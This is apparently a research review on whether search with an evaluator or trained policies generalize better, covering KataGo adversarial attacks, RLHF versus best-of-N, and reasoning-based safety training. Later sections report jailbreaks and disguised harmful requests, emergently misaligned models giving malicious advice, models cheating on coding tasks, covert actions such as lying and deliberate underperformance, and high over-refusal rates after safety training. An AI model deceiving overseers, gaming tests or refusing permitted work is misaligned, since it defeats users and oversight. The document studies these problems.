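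Search works here because the network's value estimate is usually right where its policy is wrong. In 97% of these puzzles, the value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy preferred, so the search only had to try the correct move and compare the two estimates.

The policy's mistake still slowed the search. With move suggestions from the second-to-last layer, the search solved 75.3% of the puzzles in eight visits instead of 53.7%. A search with a good evaluator can overcome a poor policy, but it needs more visits to do so.

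The search also fails on a few puzzles. In a separate experiment, the team ran the search that Leela uses to produce its training targets, which stopped after a median of 861 visits. It missed the solution in only 49 puzzles. In most of those, the value estimate wrongly rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search visited that position few times.

Hand-built search also misjudges some positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows positions where Leela's networks recognize a trapped piece or a fortress but leading search engines don't. A fortress is a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break, so an engine can search many moves ahead without finding any change. If its evaluator counts the stronger side's extra pieces as an advantage, the search will keep scoring the position as better for that side.

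### KataGo's blind spot

The most extensive evidence about a bad evaluator comes from Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses one network both to suggest moves and to score positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group.

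| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost most of its games. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes the program more robust without making it safe.

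This happens because KataGo's value estimates are wrong for these ring-shaped groups. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the estimate can stay high for many moves after the group can no longer be saved.

A tree search corrects such an estimate only when it reaches positions where the mistake is visible. If it considers three moves at every turn, a full tree covering seven turns has 3,279 positions, and one covering 14 turns has about 7.2 million. Going from 4,096 visits to 10 million, more than 2,000 times as many, would therefore let the search look only seven turns further ahead. If the capture is more than 14 turns away, the same mistaken evaluator scores every position in the tree.

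KataGo's tree is less regular than this because the search spends most of its visits on moves that look promising, which can delay the correction further. The policy has learned to imitate the results of KataGo's own searches, so errors in the value estimates can also affect which moves it suggests. The search also averages the scores it finds. If 99 positions after a move are scored as a 99% chance of winning and one reveals the capture, the average is still 98%, which at first does little to steer the search toward other moves.

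With enough visits, though, the search reaches the capture, and the rules of the game then remove the stones regardless of what the network predicted. In best-of-N with a reward model, no exact rule corrects the reward model, and drawing more responses only produces more scores from it.

Wang's team had earlier found a different weakness that a written rule could fix. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into ending the game too early with a pass. The team then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before. The rule worked because a program can check exactly when passing is safe. A similar fix for ring-shaped groups would need an exact test of which groups are in danger, and no one has a simple test for that.

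### Training against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was already in progress. By May 2023, KataGo without search beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. With 32 visits, it won all 50 games. Against this known attack, a small change to the training data worked far better than searching with ten million visits per move.

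But the defense didn't carry over to variations on the attack. Wang's team trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still using the ring-shaped group in a slightly different form. At 100,000 visits, it won only 17.5% of 40 games. Search therefore seems to have helped the network more after its defensive training than before, perhaps because its value estimates were now wrong in fewer positions.

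*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. In the first, KataGo's developers continued training it on examples of the attack. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, which some people suspected made large rings hard to recognize, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

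| Defense | Losses to a newly trained adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defended programs differ in strength and their adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the defenses. It does show that none of them was enough. During the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time with a few hundred visits, but the next adversary found another version of the ring. To a human, these versions look much alike and are equally easy to defend against.

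Because the transformer also failed, the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues also describe a hybrid of the two designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), as more robust but still vulnerable. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practices only against copies of itself. If neither side ever threatens a large ring, the network gets little practice at judging one.

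Extra search stopped some of the new attacks but not others. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits and also weakened as search increased. The best ring attack on that network held up better, winning 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research organization FAR.AI. A reader of the summary suggested that such attacks delay the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. That would explain why search helps and why the amount needed varies so much.

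Tseng's team proposes judging a system partly by how efficiently extra computing at run time overcomes a weakness. By that standard, the nine-round network was better than the original KataGo, though an adversary trained with about a quarter of that network's computing budget could still often beat it. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

### Worst cases and ordinary shift

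An adversary learns to steer the game toward positions where KataGo fails, so its win rate measures the worst case rather than how often KataGo would fail on unfamiliar positions that arise by chance. Suppose KataGo badly misjudges one position in a million. This would hardly matter in ordinary play, but an adversary that can reach such a position in most games will win most games.

KataGo's results against people show how much the two measures can differ. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game badly and won the second narrowly, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the series, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. But a Go expert on Wang's team, who had studied the games of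 the adversary, which itself loses to amateurs, beat KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

The chess results are better evidence about ordinary distribution shift than the Go results, since no one designed Chess960 or the Lichess puzzles to exploit a particular network's value estimates. The chess results also favor search more clearly. But the puzzles all have a single clearly winning move, which makes them easier to solve by search than many real decisions.

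Which measure matters more depends on who chooses the inputs. Wang's team showed that a person can learn the ring attack from game records and use it without a computer, and other players have since beaten several leading Go programs the same way. According to the technology news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that deliberately strange play could beat the best Go programs. His remark suggests that players still consider the weakness usable, though it wasn't a controlled test. Developers of assistants open to the public can expect some users to look for blind spots in the same way and share what they find.

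## Language models: fine-tuning compared with best-of-N

A reader of Millidge's post proposed using one reward model both to train a policy and to select among sampled answers, then comparing the two systems on unfamiliar inputs. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran nearly the same experiment in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Their study is the most direct test of the two approaches in language models so far, but the models were small and are now several generations old.

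### One reward model, used in training and at run time

Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They first applied *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. They then trained a reward model on human comparisons between pairs of responses, and trained the SFT model further against it to produce an RLHF model. Best-of-16 sampled from the same SFT model that RLHF started from and used the same reward model to choose among the samples. The commenter had suggested omitting the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, but Kirk's team kept it.

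One task was summarizing Reddit posts. The training data had about 120,000 posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, and the shifted test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The other task, following instructions, used models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm. This task had two shifted tests. AlpacaEval is a mix of instructions from public datasets, and Sequential Instructions is a set of requests with several steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining each choice. GPT-4 compared every response with a reference response, and a system's score was the share of comparisons it won.

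On summarization, best-of-16 performed best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three performed worse on news, by similar amounts. On instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16, which beat SFT, on all three test sets. The generalization gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval, but RLHF generalized much better on Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift.

Kirk's team didn't investigate why the order changed between tasks, but they note that the tasks are very different and that the training procedures weren't identical. Length may also have contributed, since the RLHF models tended to write longer responses and GPT-4 may have been biased toward longer ones.

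For the smaller shift, to AlpacaEval, the conclusion depends on the measure. The methods' generalization gaps did not differ, but when GPT-4 compared the systems directly, the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were both about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions.

GPT-4's reliability as a judge is another source of doubt, so the team had two people repeat its comparisons for 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against the reference summary.

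| Judge | SFT, Reddit | RLHF, Reddit | SFT, news | RLHF, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| People | 40% | 48% | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4 judged that the RLHF model won three times as often as the SFT model on news (24% against 8%), but the human judges saw no difference. The sample had only 25 articles, so those rates represent six wins and two, far too few to overturn the main results. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 69–74% of individual comparisons, about as often as human raters agree with each other on this kind of data. Even so, small differences between the systems on news are weak evidence.

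### Why best-of-16 got worse on news

The reward model's choice of summary matched human preference 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news. Human raters also agree with each other less often about news summaries, about 66% of the time compared with 70% for Reddit, so noisier labels may explain much of the drop. Best-of-16 had the same generalization gap as the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model generated worse candidates, since a failing reward model would have widened the gap.

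A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the quality of the SFT model's summaries follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have correlation ρ with quality. The highest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77, so the expected quality of the selected summary is

μ + 1.77·ρ·σ

If the shift lowers μ, best-of-16 loses as much as the SFT model does. A less accurate reward model lowers ρ. Under the same assumptions, a reward model ranks a pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so an accuracy of 75.8% corresponds to ρ = 0.72 and 71.6% to ρ = 0.63. The gain from selection then falls from 1.28σ to 1.11σ, so 87% of it remains even if noisier labels explain none of the drop in accuracy.

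This shift favored search because the evaluator generalized to it better than the policy did. Kirk's team recommends best-of-N where a developer can expect the evaluator to generalize better, and suggests toxic text as an example, since recognizing it is probably easier than never writing it. The citation assistant's reward model may generalize worse than its policy, since language models did badly at telling valid references from invalid ones.

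Better candidates would help more than better ranking in a case like the news articles. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) try to improve candidates as the model writes them. When the model is very uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word), their method inserts a few tokens chosen using the gradient of a reward model's score. They report that high-quality responses became more common and that the method was less prone to exploiting the reward model's errors. It still needs a reward model whose gradient points toward better responses on the new input.

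### Smaller models and weaker evaluators

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with five OPT models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data by post length, sentiment, or whether the post came from a forum about relationships, then trained on one part and tested on the other. Best-of-N used 64 samples this time.

The smallest reward models did no better than chance, with accuracy of 48.2% at 125 million parameters and 49.8% at 350 million. At 1.3 billion, accuracy was only 53.8%. Best-of-N improved on the SFT model only above 350 million parameters. RLHF did better than best-of-64 at the middle sizes, but best-of-64 did better above 2.7 billion, on both familiar and shifted posts. Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 32 raised scores throughout, though it also widened the generalization gap in the smaller models.

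These scores came from another reward model, which the team trained on the full, unsplit data. This model probably shares some errors with the reward models that selected the responses. If so, its scores would overstate the benefit of selection and could fail to reveal overoptimization, so the OPT results are weaker evidence for best-of-N than the LLaMA results.

No later study seems to have repeated this three-way comparison under distribution shift with a recent model. The ranking of the methods already varied with the task and the model's size, so there's little reason to expect any particular ranking today. The finding that best-of-N inherits the weaknesses of its base policy is more likely to hold for recent models, because it follows from how the method works.

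### Searching over an RLHF model's answers

RLHF makes a model's answers to a given prompt much more alike, which makes it harder to get both benefits by training with RLHF and then sampling 16 answers from the result. Kirk's team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and scored their variety. For the largest OPT model, a measure based on distinct phrases fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and one based on meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

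In the formula above, less variety means a smaller σ and so a smaller gain from choosing the best answer. In experiments with LLaMA, a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model reduced variety further and generally hurt performance. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT models may be the better choice for rejection sampling, even though RLHF models usually give a better single answer.

### Preferences stored in the policy's own probabilities

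Whether an explicit evaluator generalizes better than a policy's own stored preferences is a narrower question, and researchers can test it more cleanly. They do so with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the reward-tilted policy, the optimum of the penalized RLHF objective. Solving it for the reward gives

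r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses. DPO treats the first term as the reward and adjusts the policy until preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. A response therefore gets a high *implicit* reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the reference policy. An *explicit* reward model can start from the same network and minimize the same loss on the same data, but it computes its score with an added output layer.

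Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on six preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90% of those on data from other sources. The differences were modest, though. Across five settings where the data differed from the training data, the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most. It also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses.

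Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that a policy's probabilities can contain enough information to recognize valid answers that the policy can't write. This is evidence against a popular explanation for why implicit reward models do poorly, which is that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The test was a puzzle in which a valid answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it produced no valid routes itself.

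Razin's team instead attributes the difference to wording. When training raises the score of a preferred response, it also affects the scores of other responses. In an explicit model, the effect on another response depends on how similar the network's internal representations of the two are, and these largely reflect meaning. In an implicit model, it also depends on which tokens the two share. Making one wording more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

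In a small experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agree with a statement over ones that disagree. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

Tests with ordinary preference data gave more mixed results. The percentages below are average ranking accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

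| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models performed much better on new wording. But when models trained on chat were tested on math and code, the implicit ones scored ten points higher, and Razin and colleagues did not determine why. After training on math, neither kind did much better than chance on chat and code. The earlier comparison by Lin and Seto's team used mainly chat, question answering and summaries, which may explain why explicit models did better so consistently in it.

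This suggests that an explicit reward model is the safer choice for the citation assistant if the developer expects to replace the base policy with one that phrases things differently. The evidence for preferring it in a new academic field is much weaker. All these tests measure how well a model ranks responses, though, which may not reflect how well a policy writes them.

An explicit reward model can also improve the fine-tuned policy itself. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so it can go wrong on responses the set doesn't cover. RLHF generates new responses from the policy during training and scores them with the reward model, which lets the policy benefit from the reward model's generalization. Lin, Seto and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they continued DPO for two more rounds with newly generated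 responses. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labeled the responses, but only to 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward was used.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

The RLHF and SFT models in Kirk's experiment differed in their training algorithm, in the responses they trained on, and in whether a reward model was used. Researchers have since argued over how much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the algorithm. The answer affects any comparison with search, because a weak training recipe makes policies in general look brittle.

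The case for reinforcement learning rests largely on a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, whose title includes "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Lambert describes one of the paper's tests, a visual navigation task, in *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models. The researchers trained models with absolute directions such as north and east, then tested them with relative ones such as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

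*MEM1* (2025) reports a similar collapse in an agent that answers several questions in one session. The reinforcement-learning version trained on two questions at a time, while the supervised version had more varied practice, with one, two and three at a time. With six questions, the average number of correct answers was 1.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.09 for supervised fine-tuning. With 16 questions, the averages were 1.90 and zero. The reinforcement-learning version also got much worse as questions were added, with its success rate per question falling from 41% with one question to 12% with 16.

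Lambert attributes the difference to where the training responses come from. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(π_data ‖ π), an average over responses in a fixed dataset, so it pushes the policy toward text it might never have written. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy itself and reinforces the ones that do well. Lambert cites *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model. The trained model's KL divergence from the original predicted how much it forgot, with an R² of 0.96.

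Other researchers blame the training data usually used for supervised fine-tuning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained models to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right", then changed the instructions so that the moves were numbered 1 to 4. The models kept using the old words. To confirm that the models could still solve the puzzle, the team gave them the new instructions but scored their answers by the old rules, and their success rate returned to roughly normal.

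The instructions had been identical in every training example, so the models had learned to ignore them. When Lin and Sang's team used random words for the four moves and stated their meanings in each prompt, the models handled new instructions well. To handle larger grids and extra boxes, the models also needed written reasoning in the training examples. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on Sokoban and on an arithmetic card game.

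*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on shifted tasks often peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, while accuracy on familiar tasks kept improving. One 7-billion-parameter model went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and then reinforcement learning on math. Its average score on six benchmarks outside math was 55.3 at the early peak, 51.1 at the end of supervised fine-tuning, and 54.6 after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning mostly restored what the model had lost. The loss on familiar data keeps falling after the peak, so a developer who watches only that loss wouldn't know when to stop supervised fine-tuning.

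In the newest study, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but it used less data, since reinforcement learning had eight attempts per problem. Given as many attempts, about 138,000 in all, supervised fine-tuning generalized about as well. Around 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, and including them helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

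Larger datasets also contained more of the rarely used solution methods, and Hou's team found that these methods helped on the other tasks. But some of the measured differences may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores roughly 10%, one supervised model scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests the model often did not answer in the expected format.

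*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that many studies in this dispute test whether a model keeps the abilities it had before fine-tuning, not whether it gains new ones that transfer. The navigation result concerns existing abilities, since the model scored 80.8% on the changed task before any of this training.

The later results are strong evidence against the claim that supervised fine-tuning can only memorize, but weaker evidence that a developer can do without reinforcement learning. Lin and Sang's team took its reasoning examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. In Hou's best dataset, 90% of the solutions came from a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, and 10% came from a larger model. Training on the larger model's solutions alone led to worse generalization. This fits the explanation in *RL's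 Razor*, where the benefit came from training on the model's own responses. Both sides can therefore be largely right, because supervised fine-tuning can teach a model behavior that generalizes well, while reinforcement learning may still be the practical way to find that behavior.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. In Kirk's summarization test, where the rewards came from a model of human preferences instead, RLHF had about the same generalization gap as SFT.

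### When training changes more, or less, than intended

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can affect behavior far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. It didn't do this when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned to act like an assistant that would deceive its users, as well as to write insecure code.

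Other researchers later produced the same effect in much smaller models and with other narrow datasets, including one of bad medical advice. Anthropic researchers reported in late 2025 that the effect can also arise in reinforcement learning, where a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became misaligned in other ways. OpenAI researchers found that a small amount of further fine-tuning on good examples could largely reverse the change.

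A bad scoring rule can also do harm in best-of-N, but it doesn't change the base policy's weights. If a developer applies the rule only to coding requests, the assistant's other answers stay the same, and she can restore its original behavior on coding requests by removing the rule.

Refusal training can have the opposite problem and change too little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety-trained models differed from their original versions mainly in the first few tokens of their responses to harmful requests. The training had taught the models to begin with a refusal, but it had much less influence on the rest of a response that began differently. Training on responses that start with harmful content and then turn into refusals made the models more robust. A run-time evaluator that reads the whole response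 can reject harmful content wherever it appears, but best-of-N can return a refusal only if at least one of the samples is a refusal.

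## Reasoning about rules before answering

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so they can first work out what the user is actually requesting and whether a rule forbids it.

### Partly trained, partly worked out on the spot

As with search, the model can use more computation on a harder request, in this case by writing a longer trace (the text of one chain of thought). But training determines whether the model considers the rules, which ones it recalls, and how it applies them. If those habits don't carry over to a new kind of request, the model spends the extra computation on something other than the rules.

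Some traces amount to search. Suppose a student asks the citation assistant for five recent papers on a narrow topic. The model might list eight titles in its trace, check each for signs that it is invented, drop four, and look for a fifth to add to the rest. This is search because the model generates candidates, judges them and chooses among them. In a different trace, the model might note that the rules forbid invented references and that it is unsure of every title it can think of, and conclude that it should admit it has none. That trace is serial computation without search, because the model applies a rule in several steps but never compares options.

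Even when a reasoning trace compares options, the same network generates and evaluates them. The developer therefore can't test the evaluator separately or swap it for a better one, as she can in best-of-N sampling.

### Refusals the model rarely gives

Reasoning can help only if the model has something useful to reason with. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, asked whether refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or doesn't use it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. With as few as 800 harmful examples, the model was good at refusing plainly worded harmful requests, but it did poorly on four kinds of disguised request that weren't in its training data.

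The team then sampled up to 128 answers to each request and counted an attack as a failure if a separate safety classifier labeled at least one answer safe. With 128 samples, the attacks' success rate fell by 60% on average and dropped below 10% for two of the four kinds of attack.

Wang and Qin's team concludes that the model already has enough knowledge about safety and that refusal training doesn't reliably bring it out. The test is generous, though, because a model that gave a safe answer only 1.8% of the time would still have a 90% chance of producing at least one in 128 samples. The result is better read as measuring coverage. A good enough evaluator could find a refusal among the samples, but the policy might still be very unlikely to give one by itself.

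To explain the failure, the team uses an informal bound from research on transferring models between kinds of data:

error on new attacks ≤ error on familiar ones + distance between the two + a remainder

When the researchers plotted the model's internal representations of requests, plainly harmful requests were separate from harmless ones, but disguised harmful requests overlapped with the harmless ones. They argue that a short, uniform refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on superficial cues. Such a plot is only suggestive, but the explanation resembles what happened in CoinRun, where running right was easier to learn than getting the coin.

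To fix this, they trained the model on reasoning. They put written guidelines in front of each harmful request, had a language model reason through it, and kept the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines and trained the model on the requests and the kept responses. The resulting model was considerably more robust to attacks it hadn't seen.

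The guidelines also required a safety score between 0 and 1 at each step of the reasoning, to steer later steps. This comes close to a search with a built-in evaluator. In early experiments, the model reliably wrote the scores but sometimes still failed to refuse, apparently because it did not take them into account. The team had to add a final step requiring an answer based on the scores. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because ordinary code returns the highest-scoring answer. In a chain of thought, acting on a score is a learned behavior, so it can fail on new inputs.

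### Recalling a written policy

The best-known training method of this type is *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced with its o-series reasoning models. At run time, a model trained this way infers what the user wants, recalls the relevant part of a written safety policy, applies it to the request, and answers.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example from the model o1. A user encoded a request for an untraceable way to pay, to avoid the police, and told the model not to reveal the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decodes the request, recognizes that the user wants help with wrongdoing, goes through the policy on illicit behavior, and decides it must refuse. The user gets a one-sentence refusal. The trace contains no rival drafts, so by the distinction above it isn't search.

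o1 reproduces the policy from its weights, without having it in the prompt. OpenAI trained it to do this in two stages. In the first, OpenAI took a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and gave it safety-related prompts along with the relevant policy text. The model wrote reasoning traces and answers that referred to the policy, and a second model that could read the policy filtered out the poor ones. OpenAI then deleted the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned on the remaining examples, so that the model learned to supply the policy itself. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that the policy-reading model rated highly. No person wrote traces or answers for either stage.

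Deliberative alignment therefore trains the rules into the model but still has it reason at run time about how to apply them. OpenAI has to retrain the model when the policy changes. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) studies the alternative of putting the rules in the prompt and having the model reason over them at run time. Its benchmark has 103 specifications in five scenarios, because each organization that uses a model may want its own rules and may revise them. A developer can change a rule in the prompt immediately, as she can with a run-time evaluator, but the model still has to be trained to follow rules it hasn't seen before.

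OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Both results matter because a model can always avoid more harm by refusing more of everything. But o1 and GPT-4o differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning about rules.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) tested unfamiliar inputs more directly in *Deliberative Alignment*, the paper that introduced the method. They trained a version of the model only on unencoded English safety prompts, and it generalized well to other languages and to encoded requests. Their ablations, which remove parts of the training to see what each contributes, suggest that fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refines it.

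Transfer between languages may be harder for small models. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* reports that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, safe behavior carried over to other languages better when the training data included translated reasoning as well as translated prompts. A possible reason is that a model trained without translated reasoning learns to reason about safety in English and then has to do it in another language, which is a distribution shift within the reasoning.

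In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's tests used attacks designed for models without this training, so new attacks aimed at the chain of thought could work better. He also objects that the method only helps a model follow the rules it is given. If the rules are wrong, or the model has goals that conflict with them, careful reasoning may just make it better at doing the wrong thing. A planner with a biased reward model has the same problem. One of his readers asked what a model trained this way should do when an action has only some chance of breaking a rule, or when every option breaks one. Search with a numerical evaluator can handle both cases, if crudely, by choosing the option with the best expected score.

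### Tests against covert actions

Training a model to avoid *covert actions* is harder than training it to refuse harmful requests, because covert actions include lying, falsifying work, deliberately underperforming and hiding rule violations, often in the middle of a long task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to follow a written specification against such behavior. The researchers trained the models on synthetic tasks and tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from those tasks.

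The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, a large drop under a real distribution shift and better evidence for trained reasoning than most refusal tests provide. But some of the drop probably came from *situational awareness*, meaning that the models behaved better because they recognized that they were being tested. Suppose a model acts covertly in 0.2% of the cases where it suspects a test and in 2% of the others. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten evaluations, the measured rate is 0.38%. In real use, where it might rarely suspect a test, the rate would be about five times as high.

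The study also found that models with hidden goals could keep those goals through the training, and that later training for capabilities eroded the benefit. The erosion is specific to rules stored in the policy's weights, since a separate evaluator doesn't change when the developer trains the policy further. However, the new policy's outputs may be less like those the evaluator learned to score.

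### Harm that has to be inferred

Most safety tests state the harmful aim in the request, so the model only has to recognize it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) tests cases where the model has to infer the aim. It presents each of 100 harmful requests in four ways. One includes the full request in the text, while the other three include only separate pieces of information that together imply the same aim. The pieces appear either alone or within up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated books. The final question is neutral and always the same.

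A judge model rated each response from 1 to 5 on how fully it served the original aim, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. Because partial help counted as safe, the figures somewhat overstate the models' safety.

When the aim was stated, the 15 models gave safe responses 100% of the time without the extra text and 95% in the longest contexts. When they had to infer the aim, the averages were 55% and 42%. So most of the drop came from having to infer the aim, and longer text made it worse.

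Misunderstanding the text doesn't seem to be the main reason models fail this test. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, harmless aims broken up in the same way. With the most complicated structure and the longest text, it pieced together the aim every time. When the aim was harmful, only 40% of its responses were safe. OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment, so even a model trained to reason about written rules often doesn't apply them to a conclusion it has reached itself.

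In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had already warned that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. They argue for focusing on the safety of the output instead. That seems well suited to Fu's cases, since an innocent question doesn't make dangerous instructions safe.

Fu's team also tested two ways to add safety training to a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The first two numeric columns show the share of safe responses, and the last shows how often the model refused harmless requests from a separate test.

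| Model | Aim stated | Aim inferred | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

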